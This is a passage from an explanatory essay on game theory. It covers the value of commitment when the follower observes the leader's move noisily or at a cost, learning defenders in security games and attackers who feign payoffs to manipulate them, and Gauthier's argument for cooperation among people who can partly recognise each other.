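Here L is the leader's commitment and F is the follower's best response to it. If a follower who sees nothing plays C, the leader gets 6 from C and 7p + 4(1 − p) from L, so it sticks to C when p is at most 2/3. If a follower who sees nothing plays F, the leader gets 7 from L and 6p + 10(1 − p) from C, so it sticks to L when p is at least 3/4. When p is between 2/3 and 3/4, there is no pure equilibrium.

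A leader can thus get the full benefit of commitment in pure strategies if the follower sees the move clearly three times in four, but not if the follower gets only a report that is 99 percent accurate. A follower who sees the move clearly responds to it regardless of what they expected, whereas one who relies on an imperfect report and is already certain of the move will dismiss a contrary report as an error.

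At p = 3/4 or above, followers get 2 whether or not they see the leader's move, compared with 6 if the leader knew that none of them could see it. Followers do worse because the leader knows they can probably see its move. Seeing the move does help a follower when the leader is unpredictable. At p = 0.7, the leader plays L two-thirds of the time, and a follower who sees the move gets 3.33 on average, compared with 2.67 for one who does not.

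### Paying to look

A follower may have to pay to see the leader's move, for instance by hiring someone to watch a competitor's factory. Felix Várdy showed in 2004 that any fee, however small, has the same effect as noise in games with a few actions. If the leader's plan is certain, the follower has no reason to pay to confirm it, so the leader loses the advantage of commitment in pure strategies.

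Here too, the leader keeps its full advantage when both players mix. In Bagwell's game, let the fee for looking be k, and let the leader play S with probability 1 − k. A follower who plays S without looking loses 1 whenever the leader has played C. Looking therefore gains the follower k on average, which equals the fee, so it is indifferent between looking and not looking. Suppose it looks half the time. The leader gets 5 from S whether or not the follower looks. From C it gets 4 if the follower looks and 6 if it does not, which also averages 5.

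In many economic settings, however, the leader cannot mix like this. *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* (Morgan and Várdy, 2005) studies contests in which two players spend effort or money to win a prize. Suppose two groups lobby for a licence worth 150 to the first and 100 to the second, and each group's chance of winning equals its share of total spending.

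| | First group spends | Second group spends | First group's average gain | Second group's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose at once | 36 | 24 | 54 | 16 |
| The second sees the first's spending for free | 56.25 | 18.75 | 56.25 | 6.25 |
| The second must pay to see it | 36 | 24 | 54 | 16 |

Because extra spending brings diminishing returns, the first group has a single best amount to spend for any given chance that the second group looks. It therefore never randomizes, since that would require two amounts to be equally good. The second group can work out the best amount for itself, so looking is never worth the fee, and the first group gains nothing by moving early. A fee of one cent is enough to raise the second group's payoff from 6.25 back to 16, even though the group never pays it.

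The result reverses if the follower can pay to see how well the leader's effort worked. Morgan and Várdy call this a tournament and give the example of a long jumper who sees how far a rival jumped but not how hard the rival tried. Because luck affects the distance, the second jumper benefits from seeing it even if the rival's effort is perfectly predictable, and will pay a small enough fee to do so. The first jumper then keeps the whole benefit of going first. Lobbying is usually closer to a contest, because nobody knows how effective it was until the legislature votes.

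A later paper, *The Fragility of Commitment* (2013), finds the same collapse in standard models of firms that set quantities or prices. It also finds that commitment regains its value if players are not fully rational and only choose better actions more often than worse ones. This fits the arithmetic of mistakes above, since a follower has reason to watch a leader who sometimes errs.

*Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) lets the follower buy a more or less precise signal of the leader's move, instead of assuming a perfect view or none. If the leader is the favourite to win, there is a mixed equilibrium in which it earns more than it would if the follower could see its move for free. The model assumes that a wrong signal follows the same probabilities as the leader's mixed strategy. This simplifies the mathematics but is hard to defend for,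 say, a private detective's report, so the result is weaker evidence that the value of commitment survives in real contests.

### Doubt about whether anyone can see

So far, both players have known how well the follower can see the first mover's move. *Rationalizability, Observability and Common Knowledge* (Penta and Zuazo-Garin, 2021) drops this assumption. In its leading example, Ann and Bob want to coordinate but disagree about how.

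| | Bob plays L | Bob plays C | Bob plays R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann plays U** | 4, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann plays M** | 0, 0 | 2, 4 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann plays D** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Ann chooses first. If it were common knowledge that Bob sees her choice, she would play U and he would play L. Suppose instead that he sees nothing and both of them know this, but Bob thinks that Ann thinks it is common knowledge that he can see. He then expects her to play U, so he plays L. If Ann knows he thinks this, she plays U. If Bob knows that she knows, he still plays L. The same reasoning applies at each higher level, so Ann still gets her favourite outcome even if both know that Bob sees nothing, both know that they both know it, and so on up to any finite level.

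Penta and Zuazo-Garin prove that this happens in a broad class of games for all but exceptional patterns of belief. If there could also be doubt about whether Ann sees Bob's choice, neither player is sure to get the advantage.

David Kreps reported in 1990 that when Stanford students played a similar game, the player who moved first got their preferred equilibrium over 70 percent of the time, although the second player could not see the move. Later experiments found the same pattern. The argument above seems to explain it, but people are unlikely to reason through dozens of levels of belief, and Penta and Zuazo-Garin (2018) concede in *Rationalizability and Observability*, an earlier version of the paper, that their logic may not describe how people think. A simpler explanation is that moving first makes one equilibrium stand out and both players settle on it.

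Neither explanation helps the leader in Bagwell's game if it knows that the follower sees nothing. Ann's favourite outcome is an equilibrium even when neither player sees the other's choice, so she only needs Bob to expect it. But Bagwell's leader would rather play C even if the follower expected S.

### Noisy commitment in the laboratory

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, had students in Berlin play a version of Bagwell's game for money, with different payoffs but the same equilibrium probabilities. In the noisy sessions, each leader wrote a choice on a sticker, stuck it inside an envelope and drew a numbered chip from an urn. The chip determined whether the experimenters wrote the true choice or the false one on the outside. The follower read the outside and chose before opening the envelope. No one played with the same partner twice.

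| Chance of a wrong report | Leaders playing S in the first round | Leaders playing S in the last round | Both play S, all rounds | Both play C, all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, 5 rounds | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 69% | 22% |
| 1%, 5 rounds | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 74% | 13% |
| 10%, 5 rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 47% | 40% |
| 10%, 10 rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 61% | 24% |

With 10 percent noise, most leaders started with C, as Bagwell's result would suggest, but moved towards S with experience. The two who still played C at the end of the ten-round session said it felt less risky. With 1 percent noise, leaders ended up playing S more often than with no noise. Huck and Müller think this was because the game without noise was so simple that some students got bored and started to vary their choices.

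Followers acted on the reports. When they read "S" in the noisy sessions, they answered with C only 16 times out of 212, which is strong evidence against the pure equilibrium, in which they would answer with C every time. The published version of *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (2000) covers four levels of signal quality and again finds no support for Bagwell's prediction among experienced players.

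Huck and Müller think their players may have converged on the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium. The leaders' last-round choices are consistent with it, but the followers' choices don't appear to be. In that equilibrium, a follower who reads "C" should play S 49 percent of the time with 1 percent noise and 38 percent of the time with 10 percent noise. In the round-by-round counts for the noisy sessions, followers answered only 14 of 102 reports of C with S, so they mostly believed what they read.

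Followers were right to trust the reports. Leaders played C in 17 percent of the games with 1 percent noise, and in 49 and 29 percent of the games in the two sessions with 10 percent noise. In every session, leaders played C more often than the reports were wrong, so a report of C was probably true. Because followers trusted the reports, the leaders' best response was S, and most leaders learned to play it. The experiment looks more like the case of a leader who makes mistakes than like a mixed-strategy equilibrium.

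In *The quality of the signal matters* (1999), a follow-up to the experiment, Müller found that the leaders benefited because of the signal's quality and not, as in Kreps's classroom, because everyone knew who had moved first. Müller also found further evidence that timing alone cannot make people play something that is not an equilibrium. This fits the difference between the positions of Ann and Bagwell's leader.

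In *Noisy leadership*, Müller, Spiegel and Güth (2002) tested the blocked view, in which followers saw either the leader's exact output or nothing. As the theory predicts, leaders gained more when followers were more likely to see their output. But leaders did not fully exploit their position, and followers who saw the leader's output tended to produce slightly more than their best response to it. A leader who expects this has less reason to choose a very large output.

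### When either player may catch a glimpse

People and animals often watch each other as they act, with no fixed leader. Unakafov, Schultze and colleagues, in *Emergence and suppression of cooperation by action visibility in transparent games* (2019), simulated populations playing repeated games in which each player had some probability of seeing the partner's current choice before making its own. Successful strategies spread and unsuccessful ones died out, so players didn't have to work out an equilibrium. Even a small probability of seeing the partner's choice substantially changed which strategies succeeded.

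Visibility increased cooperation in a coordination game. The bridge example in the first section shows a possible reason, since a driver who sees the other car set off can wait instead of blocking it. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, visibility disrupted cooperation. A player who sees its partner cooperate can defect without any risk of meeting a defection in that round. Visibility could also have helped cooperation, because a player who sees its partner defect can retaliate in the same round instead of a round later.

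At moderate levels of visibility, two familiar strategies dominated both games. Tit-for-tat copies the partner's previous move, and "win–stay, lose–shift" repeats a move that went well and changes one that went badly. When players were very likely to see each other's choices, a "Leader-Follower" strategy emerged in both games.

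## A guard who must learn what an attacker wants

The leaders in the last section knew how the follower would respond, but could not be sure that the follower saw their move clearly. Guards often have the opposite problem. A thief can watch a museum for weeks and learn how often the guard visits each room, while the guard does not know which room the thief most wants to rob.

Computer scientists model this as a game in which a defender commits to a mixed strategy, such as a random patrol, and an attacker who knows the probabilities picks a target. *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To* (Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala, 2009) gives the example of ARMOR, a program that Los Angeles International Airport used to place checkpoints on its approach roads and plan its dog patrols. Such programs usually need the attacker's payoffs as an input. Letchford and his co-authors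 asked whether a defender could learn enough by trying out commitments and watching how the attacker responds.

### Learning from choices alone

Suppose a guard can protect one of two sites each night. She covers site A with probability x and site B otherwise. If the attacker hits the unguarded site, she loses 4 at A or 1 at B, and he gains 1 at either. If he hits the guarded site, neither of them gains or loses anything.

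| | He hits A | He hits B |
|---|---|---|
| Guard's average loss | 4(1 − x) | x |
| Attacker's average gain | 1 − x | x |

He hits A if x is below 1/2 and B if it is above. She loses more than 2 on average if he hits A but only x if he hits B, so she wants x as low as possible without making him hit A. Her best commitment is x = 1/2, where he is indifferent. Theorists usually assume that the follower breaks such ties in the leader's favour, because the leader can make him strictly prefer that choice by changing x very slightly. He therefore hits B, she loses 1/2 and he gains 1/2.

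The guard can find this patrol without knowing what the sites are worth to the attacker. She tries x = 0.5 and he hits B, so she tries 0.25 and he hits A. She then tries 0.375, and keeps halving the range each night until she has found the point where he switches. She never learns whether he values the sites at 1 each or 1,000 each, but she doesn't need to, because he switches at the same point either way. She is learning his response function, and his type affects her only through that function.

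With more sites, Letchford and colleagues treat the leader's possible mixed strategies as a space divided into regions, one for each action the follower might choose. The borders are flat because average payoffs change in proportion to the probabilities. The leader first tries random commitments until she has seen each response at least once. She then tries a commitment that could still belong to either of two regions and searches along the line from it to a point whose response she already knows until she finds a border. A few more searches nearby determine the border's angle. When no such commitments remain, she uses her own payoffs to calculate the best commitment in each region and picks the best of these.

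If the leader has d actions and the follower has k, the number of trials is at most proportional to (k log k)/ε + dk²L, where L measures the precision required and ε is the smallest relevant region's share of the space. The first term is large when that region is tiny, because random trials rarely land in it. Later algorithms for security games need fewer trials. With n targets, the method in *Learning Optimal Commitment to Overcome Insecurity* (Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia, 2014) needs on the order of n^6.5 × L trials, and *Learning Optimal Strategies to Commit To* (Peng, Shen and colleagues, 2019) reduces this to n³ × L. For ten targets, that is about 3,000 times fewer, ignoring constants.

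Letchford and colleagues recognized that a follower could mislead a leader who learns this way. They ruled this out by assuming that the leader faces a new follower in every round, or that the follower cares only about the current round.

### An attacker who pretends

Now suppose the same attacker returns every night and knows that the guard is learning. He acts as if A were worth v to him and B were worth 1. An attacker with those values would hit A as long as v(1 − x) is more than x, so he would switch to B at x = v/(1 + v).

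If the guard sets x slightly above the switching point, the attacker hits B and she loses v/(1 + v). If she sets it slightly below, he hits A and she loses 4/(1 + v). She prefers an attack on B when v is less than 4.

| Pretended value of A | Guard's x | Site he hits | Guard's loss | His true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (honest) | 1/2 | B | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2/3 | B | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 4/5 | B | 4/5 | 4/5 |
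| 9 | 9/10 | A | 2/5 | 1/10 |

By pretending that A is worth 4, the attacker draws the guard away from B and raises his gain from 1/2 to 4/5. At exactly 4 she does not care which site he attacks, so he can pretend that A is worth 3.9 to be safe. A larger pretence fails because she then covers A so heavily that she would rather he attacked it, and she steers him there. To keep up the pretence, he has to attack A even though she guards it nine times in ten.

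No other lie could earn him more than 4/5. If the guard always sets x = 4/5, she loses 4/5 whichever site he hits. This is her **maximin strategy**, which gives her the best guaranteed result against any opponent. She would never make a commitment if she expected to lose more by it. When he hits B, his gain equals her loss, so it can't exceed 4/5. When he hits A, he gains only a quarter of what she loses, which is at most 1/5.

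*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) proves that this pattern is general in security games. An attacker can always achieve his best possible result by getting the defender to play her maximin strategy. If that strategy gives every target some cover but none full cover, he can do this by pretending that her losses are his gains, as our attacker does when he acts as if A were worth 4. Her learning is then pointless, because she could have worked out her maximin strategy without watching anyone.

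The attacker can also lie by hiding his interest in a target. In the paper's example, targets A and B matter equally to the defender, but the attacker values A at 3 and B at 1. If he hides his preference for A, the defender reduces A's cover from 3/4 to 1/2, and his average gain doubles from 3/4 to 3/2.

Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, extend the analysis to all games with a finite number of actions. They show that a follower can induce any combination of a leader's commitment and his own response, as long as it gives the leader at least her maximin payoff. The basic idea is to threaten the most harmful response to every commitment except the one he wants. A crude version of this threat might give him away, since no real payoffs would produce it, but Birmpas and colleagues prove he can always invent payoffs that produce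 the same result.

Finding the best lie is also easy. For each of his actions, the follower finds the commitment that maximises his true payoff while leaving the leader with her maximin payoff, then picks the best of these. This takes polynomial time, so the work grows only moderately with the size of the game. *Optimal Private Payoff Manipulation against Commitment in Extensive-form Games* (Chen, Deng and Li, 2022) shows that the best lie is still easy to compute when the game has several stages.

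### What a suspicious guard can do

The guard in the example loses because she always plays the best patrol against whatever type the attacker appears to be. She could instead commit to a policy that lists a patrol for each type he might imitate. Suppose she knows that he either values both sites at 1 or values A at 4 and B at 1. She announces that if he acts like someone who values A at 4, she will set x just below 4/5, not just above it. An attacker who really has those values will hit A, and she loses almost exactly as much as she would from an attack on B. An attacker who values both sites at 1 but pretends to value A at 4 would also have to hit A and would gain only about 1/5, so he does better by being honest and gaining 1/2.

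*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) introduced this idea with the example of a ranger protecting two conservation areas from a poacher. In some seasons, the poacher much prefers the first area but gains by acting as if he likes both equally. The ranger can deter this pretense by nudging any poacher who appears to like both equally towards the second area. This lowers her payoff by 0.005 when his indifference is real, but raises her average payoff from 0 to 0.2475.

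Deterring a liar sometimes requires the guard to accept a larger loss than this. Suppose the two-site attacker might value A at 1.5 instead of 4. If the guard takes his behaviour at face value, she sets x = 0.6, and a liar gains 0.6 instead of 0.5. She could deter the liar by tipping anyone who acts as if he values A at 1.5 towards A, but if his preference is real, she loses 1.6 instead of 0.6. Tossing a coin to decide which way to tip him halves the extra loss. The liar then averages 0.5, no more than he gets by being honest, and she loses an average of 1.1 to an attacker whose preference is real. This is worthwhile only if fewer than one attacker in six really values A at 1.5; otherwise, she should tolerate the lie.

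With many possible types, the best menu is very hard to find. According to the poaching paper, in general games with n types, no fast algorithm can guarantee the leader much more than 1/n of the best achievable payoff unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. The problem becomes easy if the leader randomises, as with the coin toss, and considers only menus that make honesty the follower's best policy. It is also easier in security games, where the paper on learning defenders gives a fast algorithm for a finite list of types. The algorithm guarantees the defender the largest possible share of the payoff she would get against an honest attacker.

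A follower can easily find the best lie against a naive leader, while a leader may struggle to find the best defence. But in Gan and colleagues' simulations with random payoffs, even a leader who believed everything usually did almost as well as she would have against an honest follower. Some lies even help the leader. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where one player commits first, a follower can pretend to prefer mutual cooperation to betrayal. If he then has to act on that pretended preference, both players lose 1 instead of 2.

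This should give a guard only limited comfort, because random payoffs make the two sides' interests less opposed than those of a guard and a thief. In Gan and colleagues' simulations of security games, ignoring deception also did little harm at first. They then added one more possible type of attacker, which few real guards could rule out, whose gains exactly equal the defender's losses. Every attacker now had an incentive to imitate that type, and defenders who ignored deception did much worse than those with the best policy.

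### The cost of keeping up the act

These results assume that the attacker imitates the same type throughout the game, and they leave out what he loses while the guard is learning. The two-site example shows how large that loss might be. Suppose the guard searches for five nights as before, then settles on the lowest x at which the attacker hit B.

| Night | Honest: x | Site hit | Gain | Pretending A is worth 4: x | Site hit | Gain |
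|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | B | 0.5 | 0.5 | A | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | A | 0.75 | 0.75 | A | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.375 | A | 0.63 | 0.875 | B | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.438 | A | 0.56 | 0.813 | B | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.469 | A | 0.53 | 0.781 | A | 0.22 |
| Each later night | 0.5 | B | 0.5 | 0.813 | B | 0.81 |

By the end of the fifth night, the pretender is about 0.31 behind. He catches up on the sixth night and is ahead from the seventh. Pretending therefore benefits an attacker who plans to come for a year, but not one who plans to come only once.

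After the search, this pretender no longer has to keep up his act, because B really is his best target when the guard is mostly at A. Under the policy of tipping him towards A, he does have to keep it up. He would gain almost 4/5 by hitting B once, but this would show the guard that he had lied. The policy therefore works best against an attacker who expects to come back, and poorly against one making his last attack.

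A leader can also make lying less attractive by reacting slowly. Suppose a single false attack on A, at x = 0.75, would permanently move the guard from 1/2 to 4/5. The attacker gives up 0.5 tonight to gain 0.3 every night after the guard changes. If he values each night at 90 percent of the one before and the guard changes the next night, the later gains are worth 2.7 to him. If the guard changes after twenty nights, they are worth only 0.36, so he is better off being honest. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, build learning methods on this principle, which they call "minimally reactive". The leader learns more slowly in exchange for responses that are close to honest. This works only if the follower is less patient than the leader.

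The attacker also needs to know what the guard stands to lose. If he thinks she would lose 6 at site A, he will pretend to value it at 6, and she will cover it six times in seven and steer him towards it. He then gets 1/7, instead of the 1/2 he would get by being honest. If he guesses 3, he gets 3/4, almost as much as from the best lie. An attacker who isn't sure what she would lose should therefore exaggerate less.

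The attacker can also experiment. If he pretends that A is worth 2, the guard steers him towards B, and if he pretends that it is worth 9, she steers him towards A. Her loss at A would therefore be between 2 and 9 times her loss at B, and he can narrow the range by trying values in between. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023) studies a follower who doesn't know the leader's payoffs at first and learns them from the commitments she makes in reply to his feigned responses.

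### Learning from a patient opponent

A leader may seem to have no reason to learn about a follower who is as patient as she is and knows exactly how she learns. Economists have long known a result of this kind for pricing, which *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (Albert, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) calls the No Learning Theorem. A seller repeatedly meets a buyer whose value for the good never changes. If she commits in advance to a rule for adjusting her price, no rule earns more on average than offering the best single price every time. Any rule that lowers the price after a refusal gives the buyer a reason to refuse prices he would otherwise accept.

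Albert and colleagues argue that pricing is an exception, and that even a small change to the problem can make learning profitable. Suppose a buyer values an item at 8, 35 or 96 with equal probability, and the seller meets him twice. If she can ask for 96, she should do so both times, which earns her 32 per round on average. Now suppose she can ask only for 22, 40 or 61, or commit to a random choice among them before he decides. Her best fixed strategy is to ask for 35 on average, which earns her 23.3 per round. She does better by asking for 61 first, then keeping that price if he buys and switching to an average of 35 if he refuses. A buyer who values the item at 96 gains 70 in total by buying both times, but only 61 by refusing at first to get the lower price. He therefore buys both times, and the seller earns 26.2 per round on average.

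They also prove that a leader can gain from learning in a long enough game if, at her best fixed strategy, some group of types responds differently from all the others and she would treat that group differently if she could identify it. In their proof, the leader uses what she has learned only in the last round, so a liar loses by lying in every earlier round and gains only once. The two-site guard could do something similar by setting x = 0.6 for two nights and treating the attacker as keen on A on the third night only if he hit A both times. An attacker who lied would then lose 0.2 on each of the first two nights and gain at most 0.3 on the third.

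In games with randomly drawn follower payoffs, the probability that learning benefits the leader approaches 1 as the number of types grows. Real thieves' payoffs are not random, so this result has the same limitation as the simulations above. The leader must also be able to commit to ignoring what she learns until the end. Without that commitment, followers hide what they can do. Workers, for example, hold back this year to avoid a higher target next year, which economists call the ratchet effect.

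A patient follower can hurt the leader more the further he is willing to depart from his best response. In *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026) study a game where the leader sees the follower's actions with some noise, and they give him a budget for the sum of his squared departures. If he always plays his best response, her total loss from not knowing his type grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so her loss per round shrinks towards zero. If his budget grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so does her total loss. No learning rule of the broad kind they study can prevent this, because a rule that told similar types apart accurately would let a follower of one type profit by imitating another.

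They also find that the leader can benefit when the follower has a small budget for manipulation. If her learning rule is biased, a follower who pushes her estimate in his preferred direction may happen to correct part of the bias. With a larger budget, he overshoots and she is worse off.

Arslantas, Donmez and colleagues (2025), in *Omniscient Attacker in Stochastic Security Games with Interdependent Nodes*, simulated a defender that used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to protect a network. An attacker who knew how the defender learned did significantly better than the naive defender. The result is closer to a worst case than a forecast, because this attacker knew far more than a burglar who watches a patrol.

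A leader can also exploit a follower who learns. A guard might leave B open until a thief gets used to robbing it, then wait for him there. *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026) analyses this trick against followers who use a common algorithm that favours actions whose payoffs might turn out to be high. The leader first rewards the action she wants, then switches to a strategy against which that action is no longer the follower's best response. In a certain class of games, she earns more this way than from the best fixed commitment. Whether such tricks work depends on how the follower learns. According to *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), when both sides' payoffs are known, a leader can exploit some followers who learn to do as well as the best single action in hindsight. She can't do so in the long run if the follower also learns to play so that he would have gained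 nothing by replacing one of his actions with another every time he used it.

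## Cooperators who can partly recognise each other

Unlike the attacker in the last section, who gained by hiding his aims, trustworthy people have a reason to reveal theirs. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, two people who would keep their word can both do better than two who wouldn't, as long as each can tell what sort of person the other is.

The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that people can tell cooperators from defectors often enough to make honesty the better policy. He was answering the "Foole" in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan*, who sees no reason to keep an agreement when breaking it would benefit him more. Esmaeili (2021), in *Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained*, sets out Gauthier's reply, which compares two dispositions. A defector, whom Gauthier calls a straightforward maximiser, plays his best response to what others do. A cooperator,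 whom he calls a constrained maximiser, cooperates with people she takes to be cooperators and defects against everyone else, so her response function depends on the other player's type rather than his move.

If people are opaque, the Foole is right, because nobody can see his disposition. Others cooperate with him as often as with anyone else, and he earns more each time. If people are fully transparent, cooperators work only with each other, which leaves him with the payoff from mutual defection and makes him wrong. Gauthier thought real people are in between, or "translucent", meaning that others can detect their dispositions "not with certainty, but as more than mere guesswork".

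### Gauthier's condition

Set the payoff at 1 for exploiting someone and 0 for being exploited. Mutual cooperation gives each player u₂ and mutual defection gives each u₁, with u₂ the larger. Three probabilities determine how each type fares:

- r is the share of cooperators in the population;
- p is the chance that two cooperators recognise each other, and so cooperate;
- q is the chance that a cooperator who meets a defector takes him for a cooperator, while he sees her for what she is.

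Gauthier assumes that both players defect in every other meeting. Their average payoffs are then:

Cooperator: u₁ + rp(u₂ − u₁) − (1 − r)qu₁

Defector: u₁ + rq(1 − u₁)

Both start from u₁. A cooperator gains u₂ − u₁ when she and another cooperator recognise each other, and loses u₁ when a defector fools her. A defector gains 1 − u₁ when he fools a cooperator. The cooperator does better if rp(u₂ − u₁) is greater than rq(1 − u₁) + (1 − r)qu₁. Dividing both sides by rq(u₂ − u₁) gives Gauthier's condition:

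p/q > (1 − u₁)/(u₂ − u₁) + (1 − r)u₁ / (r(u₂ − u₁))

Suppose mutual defection is worth 1/3, mutual cooperation is worth 2/3, and half the population are cooperators. The right-hand side is then 2 + 1 = 3, so p must be more than three times q. If p is 0.6 and q is 0.2, cooperators and defectors both average 0.4. If q falls to 0.1, cooperators average about 0.42 and defectors about 0.37.

How large p must be relative to q depends heavily on the gain from cooperation. If mutual cooperation were worth 0.9, p would need to be only 1.8 times q. If it were worth 0.4, barely more than mutual defection, p would have to be 15 times q. Gauthier's argument is therefore strongest for large joint projects and weakest where people could do nearly as well alone.

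### How accurate people have to be

The probabilities p and q are hard to measure directly, because each depends on two people's judgements at once. Suppose each person judges their partner independently, and takes a fraction h of cooperators and a fraction f of defectors to be cooperators. Two cooperators then recognise each other with probability p = h × h. A defector both fools a cooperator and recognises her with probability q = f × h, so p/q = h/f.

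So the condition concerns how much more often people trust a cooperator than a defector. If they are equally good at judging both types, we can turn it into a single accuracy. These are the figures for u₁ = 1/3 and u₂ = 2/3:

| Share of cooperators | p/q must exceed | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 | 92% |
| 25% | 5 | 83% |
| 50% | 3 | 75% |
| 75% | 2.33 | 70% |
| 90% | 2.11 | 68% |

Even when nearly everyone is a cooperator, people have to be right more than two-thirds of the time, compared with half the time for a coin toss.

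Franssen's *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (1994) adds a case that Gauthier left out, in which one cooperator mistakes another for a defector and exploits her by accident. One then gets 1 and the other 0, so they average 1/2, which is still more than the 1/3 each would get if both defected. Gauthier also favours cooperators too much in one respect, because he assumes that a defector must recognise his victim, when in a one-shot game a defector defects anyway. With the payoffs in the table, correcting both points changes what each type earns but not the required accuracy.

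A high rate of correct guesses can be misleading, however. Suppose three-quarters of people are cooperators. Someone who trusts everybody is right 75 percent of the time, which is above the 70 percent in the table, but he trusts defectors as often as cooperators, so his h/f is 1 and defectors will exploit him. Someone who trusts 80 percent of cooperators and 40 percent of defectors is also right 75 percent of the time. Her h/f is 2, which is much better but still below the 2.33 she needs. An experiment on whether people can spot cooperators therefore has to report its results for each type separately, or at least the share of people who cooperated.

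The share of cooperators varies between groups. *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (Frank, Gilovich and Regan, 1993) gathers several studies suggesting that economists behave in more self-interested ways than other people. If so, a cooperator among economists needs to be a better judge of character than one elsewhere.

Being recognised as a cooperator can also be a disadvantage. Suppose two people can divide the gains from a joint project so that one gets 0.95 and the other gets 0.35, slightly more than the 1/3 she would get without the project. Gauthier calls someone who would accept any such deal "broadly compliant", and he thinks others will offer her as little as they can. He recommends being "narrowly compliant", which means cooperating only on terms close to fair and efficient. The broadly compliant person is in the same position as the Japanese delegation after Hughes read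 its instructions, because the other side knows the least she will accept.

### Where the first cooperators come from

Gauthier's condition treats the share of cooperators, r, as given. With the payoffs above, it implies that cooperators do better only if r is greater than q/(p − q). If p is 0.6 and q is 0.2, that threshold is one half. Everyone then has a reason to become a cooperator if more than half the population are cooperators, and a defector if fewer are. Better recognition lowers the threshold. It drops to one-fifth if q falls to 0.1, for example, but stays above zero as long as cooperators are sometimes fooled.

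This is why Franssen objects that Gauthier's argument may apply only to a single rational person who joins a population of simple rule-followers. If everyone else is also choosing a disposition, the newcomer can't take the share of cooperators as fixed. Being a cooperator is then a good choice only if she expects enough others to choose the same, and she can't work out from Gauthier's arithmetic whether they will.

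One way around the problem is to stop treating dispositions as choices. The economist Robert Frank did this in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1987), which models people as having the tastes that best help them solve certain problems of trust. In these problems, people need to bind themselves to actions that will later look unattractive. A contract can sometimes do this, and where no contract is possible, a conscience can, as long as others can see that the person has one. Frank points out that a blush may give away a lie and embarrass the liar, but being known to blush can be a great advantage when a situation calls for trust.

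Like the free-repair guarantee in the first section, a blush is a credible signal as long as liars can't easily suppress it. But looking for it takes effort, which can keep a population permanently mixed between cooperators and defectors.

Suppose an honest person can inspect a partner closely enough to be certain of his type, but doing so lowers her payoff by 0.05. The payoffs are otherwise the same as before. If she inspects, she cooperates with honest partners and defects against the rest. If she doesn't, she cooperates with everyone. Inspecting saves her 1/3 each time she meets a defector, so it raises her expected payoff only if more than 15 percent of people are defectors.

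- If more than 85 percent of people are honest, nobody bothers to inspect. Defectors exploit everyone they meet and their share grows.
- If the honest share is between 15 and 85 percent, honest people inspect. They earn more than defectors, and the honest share grows.
- If fewer than 15 percent are honest, inspection costs more than it gains, because honest people so rarely find each other. They die out.

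The population therefore settles at 85 percent honest, unless it starts below 15 percent. At 85 percent, about 59 percent of honest people inspect their partners, and both types earn 0.57 on average. The defectors survive because some honest people have stopped inspecting. If inspection takes less from the payoff, fewer defectors remain, but they do not disappear. When it takes 0.01, the population settles at 97 percent honest.

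### Mimics

In that example, defectors do nothing to improve their disguise. A person who could blush on cue, or keep a straight face while lying, would benefit from a good reputation while still gaining from cheating. Economists who study how preferences evolve have long known about this weakness. Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, quote a warning by Robson and Samuelson: "We cannot simply assume that mimicry is impossible". Animals mimic each other, and some people make a living by misleading others about their intentions.

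Heller and Mohlin let the ability to deceive evolve alongside preferences. Each person in their model has a type, made up of a set of preferences and a level of cunning. When two people meet, the more cunning one has some chance of deceiving the other. If she succeeds, she sees her partner's preferences perfectly and can make him believe whatever she likes about what she will do. If she fails, or if they are equally cunning, each sees the other's preferences and they play a Nash equilibrium given those preferences. People choose according to their preferences, but types spread or die out according to their material payoffs minus a penalty that rises with cunning. The penalty represents either the energy that large brains use or the time spent learning to deceive instead of learning something else.

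The main result is about stable populations, in which no small group of newcomers would do better than the people already there. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only stable population is one where everyone cooperates, and it exists only if the gain from defecting against a cooperator is no more than the "effective cost of deception". This is the smallest ratio, across all levels of cunning, of a level's cost to its chance of deceiving someone at the lowest level.

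A player gets 2/3 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting a cooperator, so defecting gains 1/3. Suppose the least costly effective kind of cunning reduces a player's payoff by 0.1. If it works half the time, the effective cost of deception is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. That is below 1/3, so deceivers can invade and cooperation is unstable. If it works a quarter of the time, the effective cost is 0.4 and deceivers cannot invade.

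The cooperators in such a population would defect against any newcomer whose visible preferences might lead her to defect, so a defector who doesn't hide her preferences gains nothing by joining them. A population of defectors, by contrast, is not stable, because newcomers could defect against the locals but cooperate with each other. They would gain from cooperating and lose nothing against the locals. Robson introduced this argument, which economists call the secret handshake, in 1990.

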